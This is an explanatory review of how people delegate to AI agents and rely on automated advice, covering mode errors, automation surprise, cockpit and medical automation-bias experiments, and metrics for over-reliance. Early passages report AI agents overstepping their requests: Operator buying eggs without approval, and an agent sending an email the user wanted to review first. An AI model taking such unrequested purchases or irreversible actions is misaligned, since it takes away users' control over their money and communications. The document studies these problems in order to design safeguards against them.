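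Students with the assistant sent it an average of 0.39 messages per task when deleting or reading, 0.35 when creating and 0.25 when updating. These differences were not statistically significant. Differences between individual students were far larger and accounted for about half of the variation in chat use. Even in the group told to rely on the assistant, some students hardly used it. The instruction reduced clicks per task from about 10 with the ordinary pages to about 6, but tasks took about the same time in all three groups.

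This doesn't contradict the OpenClaw study. A student can ask an assistant to delete a record and still want to see which record it has picked. One study also measured students' stated preferences, while the other measured the number of messages. A second message about a deletion could be a careful check or a correction, but both count as reliance on the assistant. The records also belonged to an experiment, and the site automatically opened the relevant page after a change so that students could see the result. Dizon and colleagues cautiously suggest that designers build previews and confirmations into the assistant rather than rely on users to avoid it for risky work.

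### Regret, mode error and automation surprise

Aviation researchers have an older term, mode error, for a related problem. A mode is a setting that changes how a system responds to the same input, and a mode error occurs when someone acts on a wrong belief about which mode the system is in. *Mode Error in Supervisory Control*, a textbook chapter, describes this as a joint breakdown because it takes both a user who has lost track of the mode and a system whose response to the same input depends on the mode.

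Suppose a travel assistant has one mode for advice and another for bookings. A user who believes it is in advice mode types "The 07:33 looks best." The assistant might reply with the fare in advice mode but buy the ticket in booking mode.

Sarter and Woods argue in *How in the World Did We Ever Get into That Mode?* that flexible automation gives the people supervising it extra work, because they have to track its mode and what it is doing. In the 1990 airliner crash at Bangalore, for example, a pilot selected a lower altitude. Because the aircraft was within 200 feet of its previous target altitude, this also put the autopilot into a descent mode with the engines at idle. The crew discovered this only about ten seconds before impact.

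An automation surprise occurs when an automated system does something its users did not expect, or fails to do something they did expect. Mode errors can cause these surprises, as can a system that changes mode by itself. Woods and Sarter (1998), in *Learning from Automation Surprises and "Going Sour" Accidents*, found that crews usually noticed the problem from the aircraft's behaviour rather than from the displays, which could leave too little time to recover. They consider surprises most likely when a system acts without an instruction immediately beforehand, its users don't fully understand how it works, and it gives weak feedback.

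The egg purchase meets all three conditions. Fowler had given his last instruction several minutes earlier, he had not considered that a login for searching also allowed buying, and Operator had stopped sending updates. Like the pilots, Fowler learned what had happened from its effects. It isn't a clear case of delegation regret, though, because the result was bad. Even before fees, the eggs cost more than twice as much as the first ones Operator had found.

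A user can feel delegation regret without having held a wrong belief or been surprised. P18 knew that OpenClaw had an instruction to send the email. A user in this position can correctly predict what the agent will do, be satisfied with the result and still wish it had waited. In practice the categories overlap. Pochampally and colleagues count the unexpected schedule file as delegation regret, but it also fits the definition of an automation surprise.

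These problems need different remedies. A clear display of the current mode could have prevented the accidental train booking, and a live record of the agent's activity might have alerted Fowler if he had stayed at the computer. Neither would have helped P18, who needed to see the draft before it was sent.

### "Can you suggest some changes?"

People often phrase instructions as questions. "Can you fix this function?" is normally a request to fix it. "Can you suggest some changes?" is less clear. Literally, it is a request for a list of ideas, but a programmer who has just shown a coding agent a slow function might also use it as a polite way of asking for a faster one.

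Anthropic's *Prompting best practices*, a guide for developers, uses this phrase as an example of a request that Claude will sometimes answer with suggestions even when the user may have wanted changes. For users who want action, Anthropic recommends a direct instruction such as "Change this function to improve its performance."

Developers can also set whether the assistant acts or advises in the system prompt, which contains standing instructions that users generally don't see. Anthropic offers two opposite versions. One instructs Claude to make changes by default and, if the user's intent is unclear, to infer the most useful likely action and proceed. The other instructs it to default to information and recommendations, and to edit files only when the user explicitly asks. The same question could therefore produce a list of suggestions in one product and edited files in another that uses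 the same model, and users can't tell from the question box which to expect.

Anthropic's *Prompting Claude Fable 5* reports that the model occasionally takes actions nobody requested, such as drafting an email or making backup copies of code. It suggests instructing Claude to give its assessment and stop when the user is describing a problem, asking a question or thinking out loud, and to apply a fix only when the user asks for one. Under this rule, Claude should answer "Why is this function slow?" with an explanation and "Can you suggest some changes?" with a list of suggestions, although a user who wanted the changes made will then have to ask again.

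Listing suggestions seems the better default when a wrong guess about what the user wants could do harm. If the user wanted edits, they can ask for them in one more message. If the assistant makes edits the user didn't want, the user may have to find and reverse them, and a sent email or a purchase may be impossible to reverse.

### Separate modes for advice and action

Some coding assistants offer separate modes so that they don't have to guess whether "Can you suggest some changes?" is a request for advice or for action. In an ask mode, the assistant answers questions without changing anything. In a plan mode, it proposes a series of changes and waits for approval. In an act mode, it makes the changes.

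Modes are useful for people who are used to chatbots. Anthropic's *Best practices* for its coding agent Claude Code contrasts a chatbot, which answers and waits, with an agent that can run commands and change files while the user watches or steps away. Someone who expects a chatbot may not realise that an agent could respond to an ordinary question by starting work.

But separate modes make mode errors possible. A user may forget to switch back from act mode to ask mode, or return to a conversation the next day without remembering its mode. A small label at the edge of the screen is easy to miss. It would help to show the mode next to the box where the user types, and to change the send button from "Ask" to "Ask and edit files" when the assistant can make changes.

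A mode also has to control what the agent can do. The model may not follow a "do not make changes" instruction added in ask mode, but a misread request can't change a file or spend money if the software removes the tools for editing and buying. Anthropic recommends instructing Claude never to send money itself, but notes that the instruction doesn't enforce anything. For an agent that must never pay, it advises developers to provide a tool that prepares a payment for a person to release and no tool that can move money.

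Pochampally and colleagues propose separate permissions for each type of action. A user could let an agent search files freely but require it to ask once before saving them and every time before sending an email. These permissions match their students' ratings better than a single switch between advice and action. The researchers also warn that users may react to complicated permissions by allowing or blocking everything, and they have not yet tested their design.

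### The case against always asking

An agent that asked before every step would not have bought the eggs without Fowler's approval, but it would have been tiresome to use. Fowler described Operator's constant pauses for information as one of its biggest limitations. Futurism's *Double Agent*, an article about OpenAI's later ChatGPT Agent, calls required approvals a good safety measure but argues that they make a tool meant to automate work less useful.

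Stopping to ask does more harm when nobody is there to answer. If an agent starts a six-hour job in the evening and asks for permission after ten minutes, the user may find in the morning that it has done almost nothing. For such work, Anthropic suggests telling Claude Fable 5 to proceed with reversible actions that follow from the original request, since asking "Shall I…?" would block the work. In other settings, it recommends pausing for destructive or irreversible actions, real changes in the scope of the task, and information that only the user can provide. *Anthropic's Working with Claude Fable 5 in Claude Cowork* adds that users who spend less time checking each step can spend more time deciding what the work should be. Anthropic sells these agents and benefits when people give them more to do, but the argument doesn't depend on that.

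The students in the OpenClaw study did not want constant questions either. On average, they rated their desire to be asked for approval below the midpoint of the scale for every task except the email. Previews also have practical limits, because an agent often can't show its fifth step until it has the result of the fourth.

Pochampally and colleagues cite an older principle from the computer scientist Eric Horvitz, who argued that an automated agent should compare the expected loss from acting with the expected loss from deferring to the user. In a simple version, the agent asks when p × C is greater than q, where p is the probability that the user does not want the action, C is the loss from taking it anyway, and q is the loss from interrupting the user. If an unwanted grocery order costs $31 and a question is as bad for the user as losing 50 cents, asking is worthwhile whenever the chance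 of a mistake is above about 1.6%. If the action is opening a public web page, C is close to zero and the agent should go ahead.

The calculation can be wrong if the agent's estimate of p is wrong, and Operator may have assigned a high probability to Fowler wanting the eggs. This is a reason to require confirmation for some actions, such as purchases, even when the request seems clear. The calculation also assumes that users read the questions, which becomes less likely as the agent asks more of them.

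One question about the purpose of a task can sometimes replace many questions about its steps. Anthropic's *A field guide to Claude Fable 5* warns that Claude often fills the gaps in a vague request with assumptions that may not suit the task. Before it began searching, the agent could have asked Fowler, "Should I order the eggs or just find them?" Answering would have taken a few seconds. For an email like P18's, the useful time to ask is after the agent has drafted it and before it sends it.

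## Automation bias

An agent that asks before acting protects users only if they judge the proposal instead of accepting it automatically. Automation bias is the habit of following a machine's cue without weighing the evidence oneself. It leads to commission errors, in which a person does something wrong because a machine recommended it, and omission errors, in which a person misses a problem because a machine did not flag it.

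Suppose the assistant recommends the 07:33 to Leeds as a direct train, but the timetable below shows a change at Doncaster. A user who books the train believing it is direct makes a commission error. If the assistant doesn't mention a notice on the railway's page about engineering work on Friday, a user who overlooks the notice makes an omission error.

In *Automation bias*, Mosier, Skitka and colleagues (1998) define the bias as the errors people make when they treat a machine's cues as a "heuristic replacement" (a mental shortcut) for actively seeking and processing information. Their definition covers only the errors, not the habit behind them. Experimenters usually have to supply faulty advice to reveal that habit.

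### Complacency, trust and reasonable deference

*What is Wrong With Automation Bias?* (Jovchevski, Buijsman and Neerincx, 2026) adds the condition that the person had access to evidence that someone with the right training could recognise, without unreasonable effort, as contradicting the machine's cue. If the assistant shows no timetable and the user has no other way to look one up, booking the wrong train is still a mistake but not automation bias.

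Some researchers distinguish a weak form of automation bias, in which people don't look at contrary evidence, from a strong form, in which they look at it and follow the machine anyway. An interface could reduce the weak form by putting the evidence where users will see it. This would help less with the strong form, in which a user might read "change at Doncaster" in the contrary evidence and assume that the assistant knows better.

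Complacency means monitoring an automated system too little. Researchers usually measure it by comparing how many malfunctions people detect with automation and under manual control. A user who stops reading booking confirmations is complacent, even if the assistant has offered no advice. Complacency overlaps with omission errors, and *Exploring automation bias in human–AI collaboration* (Romeo and Conti, 2025), a review of 35 studies, treats the two terms as interchangeable.

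Automation bias appears in what people do, so it differs from trust, which is an attitude. Someone can trust an assistant and still check its work, or follow it without much trust. Jovchevski and colleagues cite a survey of Canadian judges and lawyers about software that predicts reoffending. Many did not consider it particularly reliable but preferred to use it because it reduced the professional risk of their decisions.

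Following a better judge can also be reasonable, especially on a task that people can't check themselves. Jovchevski and colleagues accept this, but argue that a good track record does not justify ignoring a known weakness. In their example, a loan officer thinks an applicant with an irregular income is probably creditworthy, though without much confidence. A scoring system rates the applicant as high risk. The officer knows that people with this pattern of income are under-represented in the system's data, but defers because the system is usually right. The deference is unreasonable because the officer already knew about this gap in the data. A bad outcome alone would not establish bias, since even an excellent judge is sometimes wrong.

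### The cockpit experiments

Mosier, Palmer and Degani (1992), in *Electronic Checklists*, compared two kinds of electronic checklist with a paper one in a simulated flight that involved an engine shutdown. According to Jovchevski and colleagues, the automated checklist advised pilots to shut down the engine that was not on fire. Although other cockpit instruments contradicted this advice, 75% of pilots using that checklist shut down the wrong engine, compared with 25% of those using the paper one.

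These percentages probably come from very few crews. *Electronic checklists* (Degani and Palmer, 1991) describes a simulation at NASA's Ames Research Center with twelve airline crews and three types of checklist: a paper one, an electronic one that required the crew to acknowledge each completed item, and an electronic one that marked items as complete by itself. If this was the same simulation and the crews were evenly divided, 75% would be three crews out of four and 25% would be one. Mosier and colleagues also compared crews working from memory with crews using a checklist, and concluded that working from memory could discourage information gathering too. Automation may therefore be only one of several ways to make a procedure so routine that people stop looking at the instruments.

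*Does automation bias decision-making?* (Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, 1999) tested the effect with a larger group and a simpler task. Skitka's final report to NASA, *Automation*, describes the study in detail. Eighty students each flew eight simulated flights of about eight minutes. They had to follow a moving target with a joystick and press buttons when a gauge entered its red zone or the aircraft passed a marked point on a map.

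Half the students had an automated aid that announced these events and told them what to do. Out of 100 events, the aid failed to announce six and gave a wrong instruction for another six. The researchers had told the students that the aid could make mistakes but that the gauges and map were always accurate, so a student could avoid every error by checking them.

Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of the six unannounced events (41%), while students without it missed 0.18 of the same six (3%). Students with the aid also followed an average of 3.92 of its six wrong instructions (65%), and 23% of these students followed all six.

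The aid still improved students' overall performance. Over all 100 events, students with the aid gave 88.7 correct responses on average, compared with 83.7 for those without it. On the 88 events for which the aid was right, the averages were 83.0 and 71.9, a gain of about eleven. On the other 12, students with the aid gave about six fewer correct responses than those without it. A less reliable aid could have left them worse off overall, unless they also checked it more often.

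Members of the same research group found a similar pattern in pilots on simulated flights. According to Aviation Today's *Safety in avionics blindly following the computer* (2000), the researchers reminded the pilots before the flights that the cockpit had five indicators of an engine fire besides the alert system. Virtually all the pilots still shut down an engine when the system gave a false fire alert. In a questionnaire afterwards, the pilots said that an alert alone was not enough to diagnose a fire, and that without other signs it would be safer to leave the engine running.

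In the 1998 study, making pilots accountable for their performance had no significant effect. But Mosier and colleagues found that pilots who felt accountable of their own accord were more likely to check the automation against other cues and less likely to make errors. The researchers looked for this pattern after the experiment, and it may simply mean that careful pilots also tend to feel responsible.

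A second crew member did not help either. Skitka compared 48 students working alone with 48 pairs on a shorter version of the flight task. Averaged over all conditions, individuals and pairs missed 1.85 of six unannounced events and followed 3.25 of six wrong instructions, with no significant difference between the two groups. The co-pilots also had 75 multiplication problems to work through, which may have used up much of the attention they were supposed to add. Real co-pilots have other duties too, but the result is weak evidence about a second person whose only job is to check.

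### Wrong advice in medicine

Most of the professionals tested in more recent experiments have been doctors. In 2023 Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to read 50 mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from a new AI system. The radiologists assigned each image a BI-RADS category, a standard rating of how suspicious it looks. The first ten suggestions were correct, to establish the system's credibility, and 12 of the remaining 40 were wrong. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, reports the share of mammograms that the radiologists rated correctly.

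| Radiologists' experience | Correct with right advice | Correct with wrong advice |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Even the very experienced radiologists got fewer than half of the mammograms right when the system's advice was wrong. The percentages compare results with right and wrong advice, so they do not measure how well the radiologists would have done alone. The system was simulated and gave wrong advice on 30% of the images after the first ten. In a hospital, radiologists might start to doubt a product that failed so often.

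Experience does not always protect people from automation bias. Jovchevski and colleagues note that in the 1998 study of pilots, the more experienced pilots were more prone to omission errors. Experienced people may be better at recognising a wrong answer, but years with equipment that has nearly always worked may make them less inclined to look for one.

Lyell and colleagues (2017) asked 120 final-year medical students to prescribe drugs on a simulated system, and included a group without advice. According to Jovchevski and colleagues, wrong advice in the simpler cases increased omission errors by 33.3% and commission errors by 65.8%, compared with no advice. Students with advice made commission errors partly because they looked up less of the information that could have exposed the mistake. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of medical education, describes a similar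 result in a simulated diagnosis study of 223 health professionals. Incorrect AI advice made them less accurate than they were without any, though correct advice made them much more accurate.

In the pathology experiment by Rosbach and colleagues (2025), the bias was closer to its strong form. Twenty-eight experts estimated the percentage of tumour cells in tissue samples, on their own and with AI advice. Jovchevski and colleagues report that the experts replaced their own assessment with the AI's in 67 of 560 assisted estimates. The change improved the estimate in 29 cases and replaced a correct assessment with a wrong one in 38, about 7% of all assisted estimates. Time pressure made these errors larger but not more frequent.

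Jovchevski and colleagues count the 38 harmful changes as automation bias. That is debatable, because an expert who was unsure and knew the AI was good may have had the same reason to switch in all 67 cases. Rosbach and colleagues did not explicitly control for confidence, so their results can't distinguish bias from a reasonable decision that turned out to be wrong.

Researchers have since run similar tests with language models. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (Qazi et al., 2025) reports a randomised trial in Pakistan with physicians trained in AI. One group received recommendations that included deliberate errors, the other received error-free ones, and the physicians could choose whether to use them. Those who received the flawed recommendations made less accurate diagnoses, despite their training. The trial's protocol,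 *Trust or Verify?*, lists 50 participants and specifies that the graders did not know which group an answer came from. Since both groups had a language model, the trial measures the harm done by errors in the advice, but not whether the physicians would have done better without a model.

### Why people follow wrong advice

Skitka and colleagues explain the bias mainly as a way to save effort. Checking takes work and the machine is usually right, so people accept its answer. If this explanation is correct, the bias should grow when checking is laborious and shrink when contrary evidence is easy to see. An earlier review by Lyell and Coiera, which Romeo and Conti summarise, supports the first prediction. It found that people are more likely to trust a machine's output unduly when the output is harder to verify.

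Skitka tested the second prediction with written scenarios. Seventy students imagined that they were flying a twin-engine aircraft and had heard a bang and smelled smoke. The computer reported a fire in engine 1, but the gauges showed that engine 2 was failing. The students made 18 choices about which engine to shut down, and each time they were told how reliable the computer and the gauges were. On a scale from −1 (always follow the gauges) to +1 (always follow the computer), the average choice was 0.01. Students mostly followed the more reliable source, which suggests that people in the flight simulator had failed to check the gauges rather than checked and discounted them.

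The students varied around the average, with one cluster favouring the computer and another the gauges. Reading a scenario is also much easier than flying a simulator while a target moves around the screen.

In two further scenarios, about a car and a nuclear power plant, students again showed no general preference for the computer. But when one source recommended acting and the other recommended doing nothing, they tended to act, particularly if doing nothing seemed dangerous. In the nuclear scenario, for example, they tended to follow whichever source recommended shutting down the reactor. The aid in the flight simulator consistently recommended an action, so some of the commission errors may have come from a preference for acting. The same could happen when an assistant shows "Book this train?", which also proposes an action.

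Another explanation is perceived authority, meaning that people may follow a machine because they believe it is more capable than they are. If so, they should sometimes follow it even after seeing evidence against it, and they should give the same advice more weight when it comes from a machine than from a person. An experiment by Klingbeil and colleagues (2024), which Jovchevski and colleagues describe, supports both predictions. Participants in a trust game studied another player's record, judged whether that player would cooperate, and then received advice labelled as coming from an AI or a human expert. Among participants who had judged cooperation very unlikely, 6% cooperated without advice and 44% cooperated when the AI advised it. The same advice from a human expert had no significant effect.

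The use of the Patriot missile system in the 2003 Iraq War may be a fatal example of automation bias. The system misidentified a British and an American aircraft, and its operators fired on them, killing three aircrew. According to Jovchevski and colleagues, investigators found that the operators had followed the system's threat classification even though they had noticed that some of its displays were incorrect.

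However, a high opinion of the machine does not explain all the cockpit results. The students in the 1999 experiment thought that the aid announced about 81% of events, when it actually announced 94%. They underestimated the accuracy of its instructions by a similar amount, but still followed most of the wrong ones. Students made more errors of both kinds if they believed that the aid improved their accuracy, or if they saw it as taking over responsibility for the gauges and map. Aviation Today compares this to social loafing, the tendency of people to work less hard in a group than alone.

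A machine can also draw attention away from other evidence. If this is the main cause, the bias should increase with workload, and people should sometimes look at a contradictory instrument without taking in the reading. The pilots in the 1998 study tended to "remember" expected cues that had not been present. This suggests that the alert shaped what they thought they had seen, although the false memories could also have formed later, when they had to explain their decisions. Skitka warns that automated aids can be so prominent that people fail to notice anything else. *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, a report from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), compares Airbus and Boeing cockpits and concludes that interfaces contribute to the bias even among highly trained users.

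Automation bias also occurs when people have only one task. Lyell and Coiera found it in computer-assisted readings of heart traces, for example, and Romeo and Conti conclude that mental load matters more than the number of tasks. In the 1999 experiment, the automated aid did not free enough attention for students to follow the moving target any better.

These causes can all operate together, as when a tired user who thinks highly of the assistant would have to open three more pages to check a train. They call for different designs, since moving the timetable closer to the recommendation makes checking easier but doesn't change the user's opinion of the assistant.

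### People who did not simply defer

In *Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making* (2022), Alon-Barkat and Busuioc tested whether people in the Netherlands defer to algorithms in public decisions. When other information gave reason for doubt, participants followed an algorithm's prediction no more closely than an equivalent prediction from a human expert. In a second experiment, participants were more likely to follow advice from either source when it matched a stereotype about a social group. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc call this selective adherence.

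Alon-Barkat and Busuioc then repeated the experiment with civil servants, who did not show general deference to the algorithm either, or selective adherence. The experiment took place soon after a scandal in which Dutch authorities had relied on a discriminatory algorithm in childcare benefit cases, and the researchers suggest that the scandal had made officials more alert to discrimination.

Their test is stricter than the usual definition of automation bias, because it requires people to defer to a machine more than to a human. Someone who follows every adviser without checking would show no automation bias on this test. Average figures can also hide selective adherence. An official could reject half of an algorithm's recommendations and appear independent, while accepting nearly all of those that fit a prejudice.

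Doctors sometimes rely on a language model too little. *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024) compared physicians who had a language model and their usual resources with physicians who had only the usual resources. According to *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI*, the median score among the 50 physicians was 76% with the model and 74% without it, which was not a significant difference. The model alone scored 16 percentage points higher than the physicians without it. If the physicians with access had copied its answers, their scores should have been much closer to the model's.

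*An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*, a clinical trial with real patients, also found no sign of copying. It compared the notes of physicians who had a chatbot's assessments with those of physicians who did not. A classifier was barely better than chance at telling the two sets apart, and they did not differ significantly in history-taking, examination, diagnosis, tests or treatment. This is good evidence against wholesale copying but weaker evidence against automation bias, because a comparison of systematic differences would probably not reveal a few cases in which a physician accepted a wrong diagnosis. The researchers also did not plant errors in the advice, and correct advice would often match what a physician would have written anyway.

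These results are consistent with people following some wrong machine advice and ignoring some correct advice. Measures of reliance need to count both errors to tell them apart.

### What reduces the bias

In Skitka's experiment with individuals and pairs, telling people to check an automated aid's instructions did not significantly reduce errors. Some students learned in training that they must verify every instruction, and half of all the students saw the word "Verify" beside each one. Other students received training that explained commission and omission errors and how to prevent them. They followed an average of 2.59 of the six wrong instructions, compared with 3.84 after ordinary training. But they missed just as many events that the aid did not announce, perhaps because an instruction on the screen can remind people to check it, and there is no such reminder when the aid gives no instruction.

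Warnings can help if they stress that the AI may be wrong. Vicente and Matute (2026), in *Warning people about the risk of AI error mitigates human acquisition*, asked participants to classify images of tissue from patients with an invented disease. They had AI suggestions for the first 60 images and worked alone on another 25. In the first experiment, some participants read that the AI was wrong 20% of the time and others that it was right 80% of the time. The two statements are equivalent, but participants who read about the errors followed fewer wrong suggestions and were less likely to repeat the AI's characteristic mistakes when they worked alone.

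In the second experiment, a general warning that AI systems can be wrong or biased also made participants less likely to adopt the AI's mistakes. The third experiment added a group that saw the warning but had no AI suggestions. Participants with AI suggestions made more errors than this group, even if they had read the same warning. The suggestions were systematically biased, so the experiment does not test how people respond to a good assistant. It suggests that a line such as "AI can make mistakes" below a text box will not undo the effect of bad advice.

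Explanations of the AI's reasoning are a less reliable remedy. Romeo and Conti found that explanations could make a system more acceptable to users without making decisions more accurate. Explanations that were too technical or demanding could increase misplaced trust, and so could very simple ones, especially among less experienced professionals who knew little about AI. In an older experiment by Dzindolet and colleagues (2002), cited by Jovchevski and colleagues, explaining why an automated aid might make mistakes increased participants' trust in it, even though they had learned that it made twice as many errors as they did. Explanations may make errors seem understandable without helping people notice later ones.

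Romeo and Conti consider user engagement the most promising remedy, because people who put more effort into checking recommendations were less complacent about wrong ones. They propose explanations that prompt users to check the advice themselves. For the train to Leeds, an explanation might say "Direct according to the timetable. Check Friday's engineering works" and link to both the timetable and the engineering works page, so that the user could check the two things most likely to spoil the journey before paying. Their review covers 19,774 participants in experiments published between 2015 and April 2025, but it excludes conference papers, and computer scientists publish much of their interface research at conferences.

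## Over-reliance and how it is measured

Over-reliance, unlike automation bias, occurs only when the advice is wrong, so researchers need a standard of correctness to identify it. If an assistant recommends the 07:33 to Leeds because it is direct, they can check the timetable. If it recommends taking a job in Leeds, there may be no standard to check against. *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (2026), a study of how people choose among AI advisers, makes this point about personal and moral questions. Researchers can still measure how closely people follow advice on such questions, but not whether they over-rely on it.

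### Measuring a change of mind

When the answer is a number, researchers often use the weight of advice:

weight of advice = (final answer − initial answer) / (advice − initial answer)

Suppose a user expects a ticket to cost £40, the assistant predicts £60, and the user then budgets £55. The user has moved £15 of the £20 towards the assistant's figure, so the weight of advice is 15/20, or 0.75. A weight of 0 means that the user ignored the advice, 1 means that they adopted it completely, and a negative weight means that they moved away from it. *Under what influence* (Campagner, Fregosi and colleagues, 2026) lists a version with absolute values, which loses the direction. With that version, a user who drops from £40 to £30 after hearing £60 would score 0.5 instead of −0.5.

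This formula doesn't include the correct answer, so a weight of 0.75 is good if the ticket costs £58 and bad if it costs £41.

For questions with a right answer, the simplest measure is the share of wrong advice that people accept:

over-reliance = wrong recommendations accepted / all wrong recommendations

Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2023), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, use this definition. It also counts people who would have made the same mistake without any advice. Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, exclude these people by asking for an answer before the advice and again after it. They then calculate two rates from the cases in which the person and the AI first disagreed:

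relative AI reliance = switches to right advice / cases where the person was first wrong and the advice was right

relative self-reliance = right answers kept / cases where the person was first right and the advice was wrong

Someone who always obeys the AI scores 1 for AI reliance and 0 for self-reliance. Someone who never listens scores the reverse.

Asking people for an answer before they see the advice is a form of cognitive forcing and can change what they do next. Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues (2025), in *AI Reliance and Decision Quality*, point out that people may anchor on their first guess, and that in many real decisions nobody makes an independent guess before seeing the advice. The two rates may therefore underestimate how readily people follow an assistant that shows its recommendation immediately.

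Researchers also use different names for the same outcome. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026), a review of these measures, compares three schemes. If a person starts with a wrong answer and accepts correct advice, this is "appropriate reliance" in one scheme, "correct AI reliance" in another and "beneficial over-reliance" in the third.

Asking people how much they rely on an AI is a poor substitute for these measures. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), self-reported reliance accounted for only about 18% of the variation in how much participants followed the AI's advice.

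### A worked example

Suppose a person answers 100 yes-or-no questions like "Will this train arrive on time?" They would get 70 right alone, and the AI gets 80 right. The person answers first, then sees the AI's answer and can switch. If the two answers agree, the person keeps theirs.

| | Person starts right | Person starts wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Advice is right (80 cases) | 56 cases, and the person keeps the answer | 24 cases, and the person switches in 18 |
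| Advice is wrong (20 cases) | 14 cases, and the person holds firm in 5 | 6 cases, and the person keeps the same wrong answer as the AI |

Relative AI reliance is 18/24, or 0.75. Relative self-reliance is 5/14, or about 0.36. The final score is 56 + 18 + 5 = 79, so the person gains nine right answers from the advice.

The person's final answers also match 15 of the AI's 20 wrong answers, an over-reliance of 75%. In six of those cases they had made the same mistake before seeing the advice, so the AI misled them in only nine. They score one point less than someone who followed the AI's advice every time.

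### Would less reliance be better?

An over-reliance of 75% does not necessarily mean that the person should have been more sceptical. The person and the AI disagreed in 38 cases, and the person refused the advice in 11 of them. Five of these refusals avoided an error and six caused one, so always following the advice would have led to one fewer error and a score of 80.

Suppose a warning makes the person more suspicious of everything the AI suggests, so they make a third fewer switches of each kind. They make 12 good switches instead of 18, and 6 bad ones instead of 9. They accept 12 wrong answers, so over-reliance falls from 75% to 60%, but their score also falls, from 79 to 76. A link to live train data that prevented three of the original nine bad switches without affecting the good ones would have raised the score to 82, higher than the AI's.

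General suspicion of the AI would not help in this example, because the AI is right in two thirds of the cases where the person switched. It would help if the AI were wrong in most of them.

Schoeffer and colleagues prove a more general version of this for yes-or-no questions. If the AI is right more than half the time and people can't tell its right answers from its wrong ones, their expected score rises steadily with the share of advice they accept. With an AI that is right in 80 cases out of 100, a person who accepts fewer than 60 recommendations can't outscore the AI, however well they choose. The person in the example accepts 89 and could score anything from 69 to 91, depending on which ones they accept.

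Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, argue that the usual definition of appropriate reliance, accepting right advice and rejecting wrong advice, leads to contradictions. The example contains such a contradiction. The person does worse than the AI alone, which suggests they should have followed it more, but 15 of their 21 final errors came from accepting wrong advice, which suggests they should have followed it less. The usual definition also treats all errors alike, whether the choice was close or the AI was clearly the worse guide.

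Guo and colleagues instead define the reliance level as the share of disagreements in which the person goes with the AI. They compare it with the level of an ideal decision-maker who knows how reliable the person and the AI are and makes the best use of the available information. In the example, the person follows the AI in 27 of the 38 disagreements (71%). An ideal decision-maker who could always tell who was right would follow it in 24 (63%) and score 94, so the person over-relies only slightly.

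The method also splits the 15-point gap between 79 and 94 into two losses. An ideal decision-maker who had to follow the AI 27 times would make all 24 good switches and three bad ones, and score 91. Three of the lost points therefore come from following the AI too often ("reliance loss"). The other 12 come from following it in the wrong cases ("discrimination loss").

If nothing on the screen helps to separate the AI's right answers from its wrong ones, the ideal decision-maker would follow the AI in all 38 disagreements, because it is right in 24 of them. By that standard, the verdict on the person with 79 points changes to under-reliance.

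Guo and colleagues found a similar division of losses when they reanalysed an experiment by Bansal and colleagues that used questions from an American law school admission test. Participants followed the AI more than they should have, but this did little harm to their results. Most of the loss came from misjudging which questions to accept its advice on, so trusting the AI more or less overall would not have helped much.

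The ideal score is hard to estimate when every question is different. For their main results, Guo and colleagues used an upper bound that in effect assumes the ideal decision-maker knows the answers. The figure of 94 here is based on the same assumption. Using an upper bound can make people look worse than they are, though a more cautious estimate led to the same conclusions.

### People with AI, people alone and AI alone

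*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combines 370 results from 106 experiments published between 2020 and mid-2023. It reports differences in Hedges' g, which divides the gap between two average scores by the spread of individual scores. People with AI did better than people alone, by 0.64, but worse than the better of the person or the AI working alone, by 0.23. The person in the worked example fits this pattern, scoring 79 points with AI, compared with 70 for the person alone and 80 for the AI alone.

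The average combines gains on some tasks with losses on others. The combination beat both people and the AI by 0.46 where people alone were better than the AI, but adding a person lowered performance by 0.54 where the AI was better. In one set of experiments with the same design, people identified birds with 81% accuracy, the AI with 73%, and the two together with 90%. In detecting fake hotel reviews, people were 55% accurate, the AI 73%, and the two together 69%. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust the AI on it.

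Nearly all of these experiments predate the wide use of chatbots. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) followed up in *AutoAnalysis*, using AI agents to find, read and code studies of generative AI. By October 2026, the agents had collected 1,955 results from 420 papers. People with AI again did better than people alone (by 0.53) but worse than whichever did better alone, the people or the AI (by 0.35). The 0.35 figure comes from only 171 results, because few experiments tested the AI by itself. The researchers checked the agents' work on just 30 papers at each stage.

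In the newer studies, combinations of people and AI did better when each handled different parts of a task. This is only an association, but it fits the worked example, where the person and the AI answer the same question and the person then has to guess which of them is right.

The shortfall against the better performer is not enough to tell whether people followed the AI too much or too little. Studies that record people's answers before they see the AI's are more informative. Campagner and colleagues analysed over 15,000 decisions by 330 clinicians in four diagnostic studies of MRI scans, heart traces, X-rays and endoscopy. The clinicians agreed with the AI in up to 81% of decisions. But agreement can be high even when the AI has no influence, because clinicians may reach the same diagnosis alone. In the worked example, the person and the AI end up agreeing in 89 cases, but the AI changes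 the person's mind in only 27.

Campagner and colleagues therefore measured influence separately, as the AI's ability to change a clinician's decision or their confidence in it. Influence was highest for X-rays, at 0.27 on their index. For MRI scans, they found a strong "self-anchoring bias", meaning that clinicians stayed with their first judgement. They concluded that this bias undermined the help the AI could have given.

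### Turning down good advice

Under-reliance means staying with a wrong first judgement when the advice is right. It is easy to overlook because a user who ignores a good recommendation and takes a slower train has no error to report. Researchers use the term "algorithm aversion" for reluctance to follow algorithms even when the algorithms outperform people. Vasconcelos and colleagues did not tell participants during the main trials whether the AI had been right because, they note, people are particularly sensitive to seeing an algorithm make a mistake.

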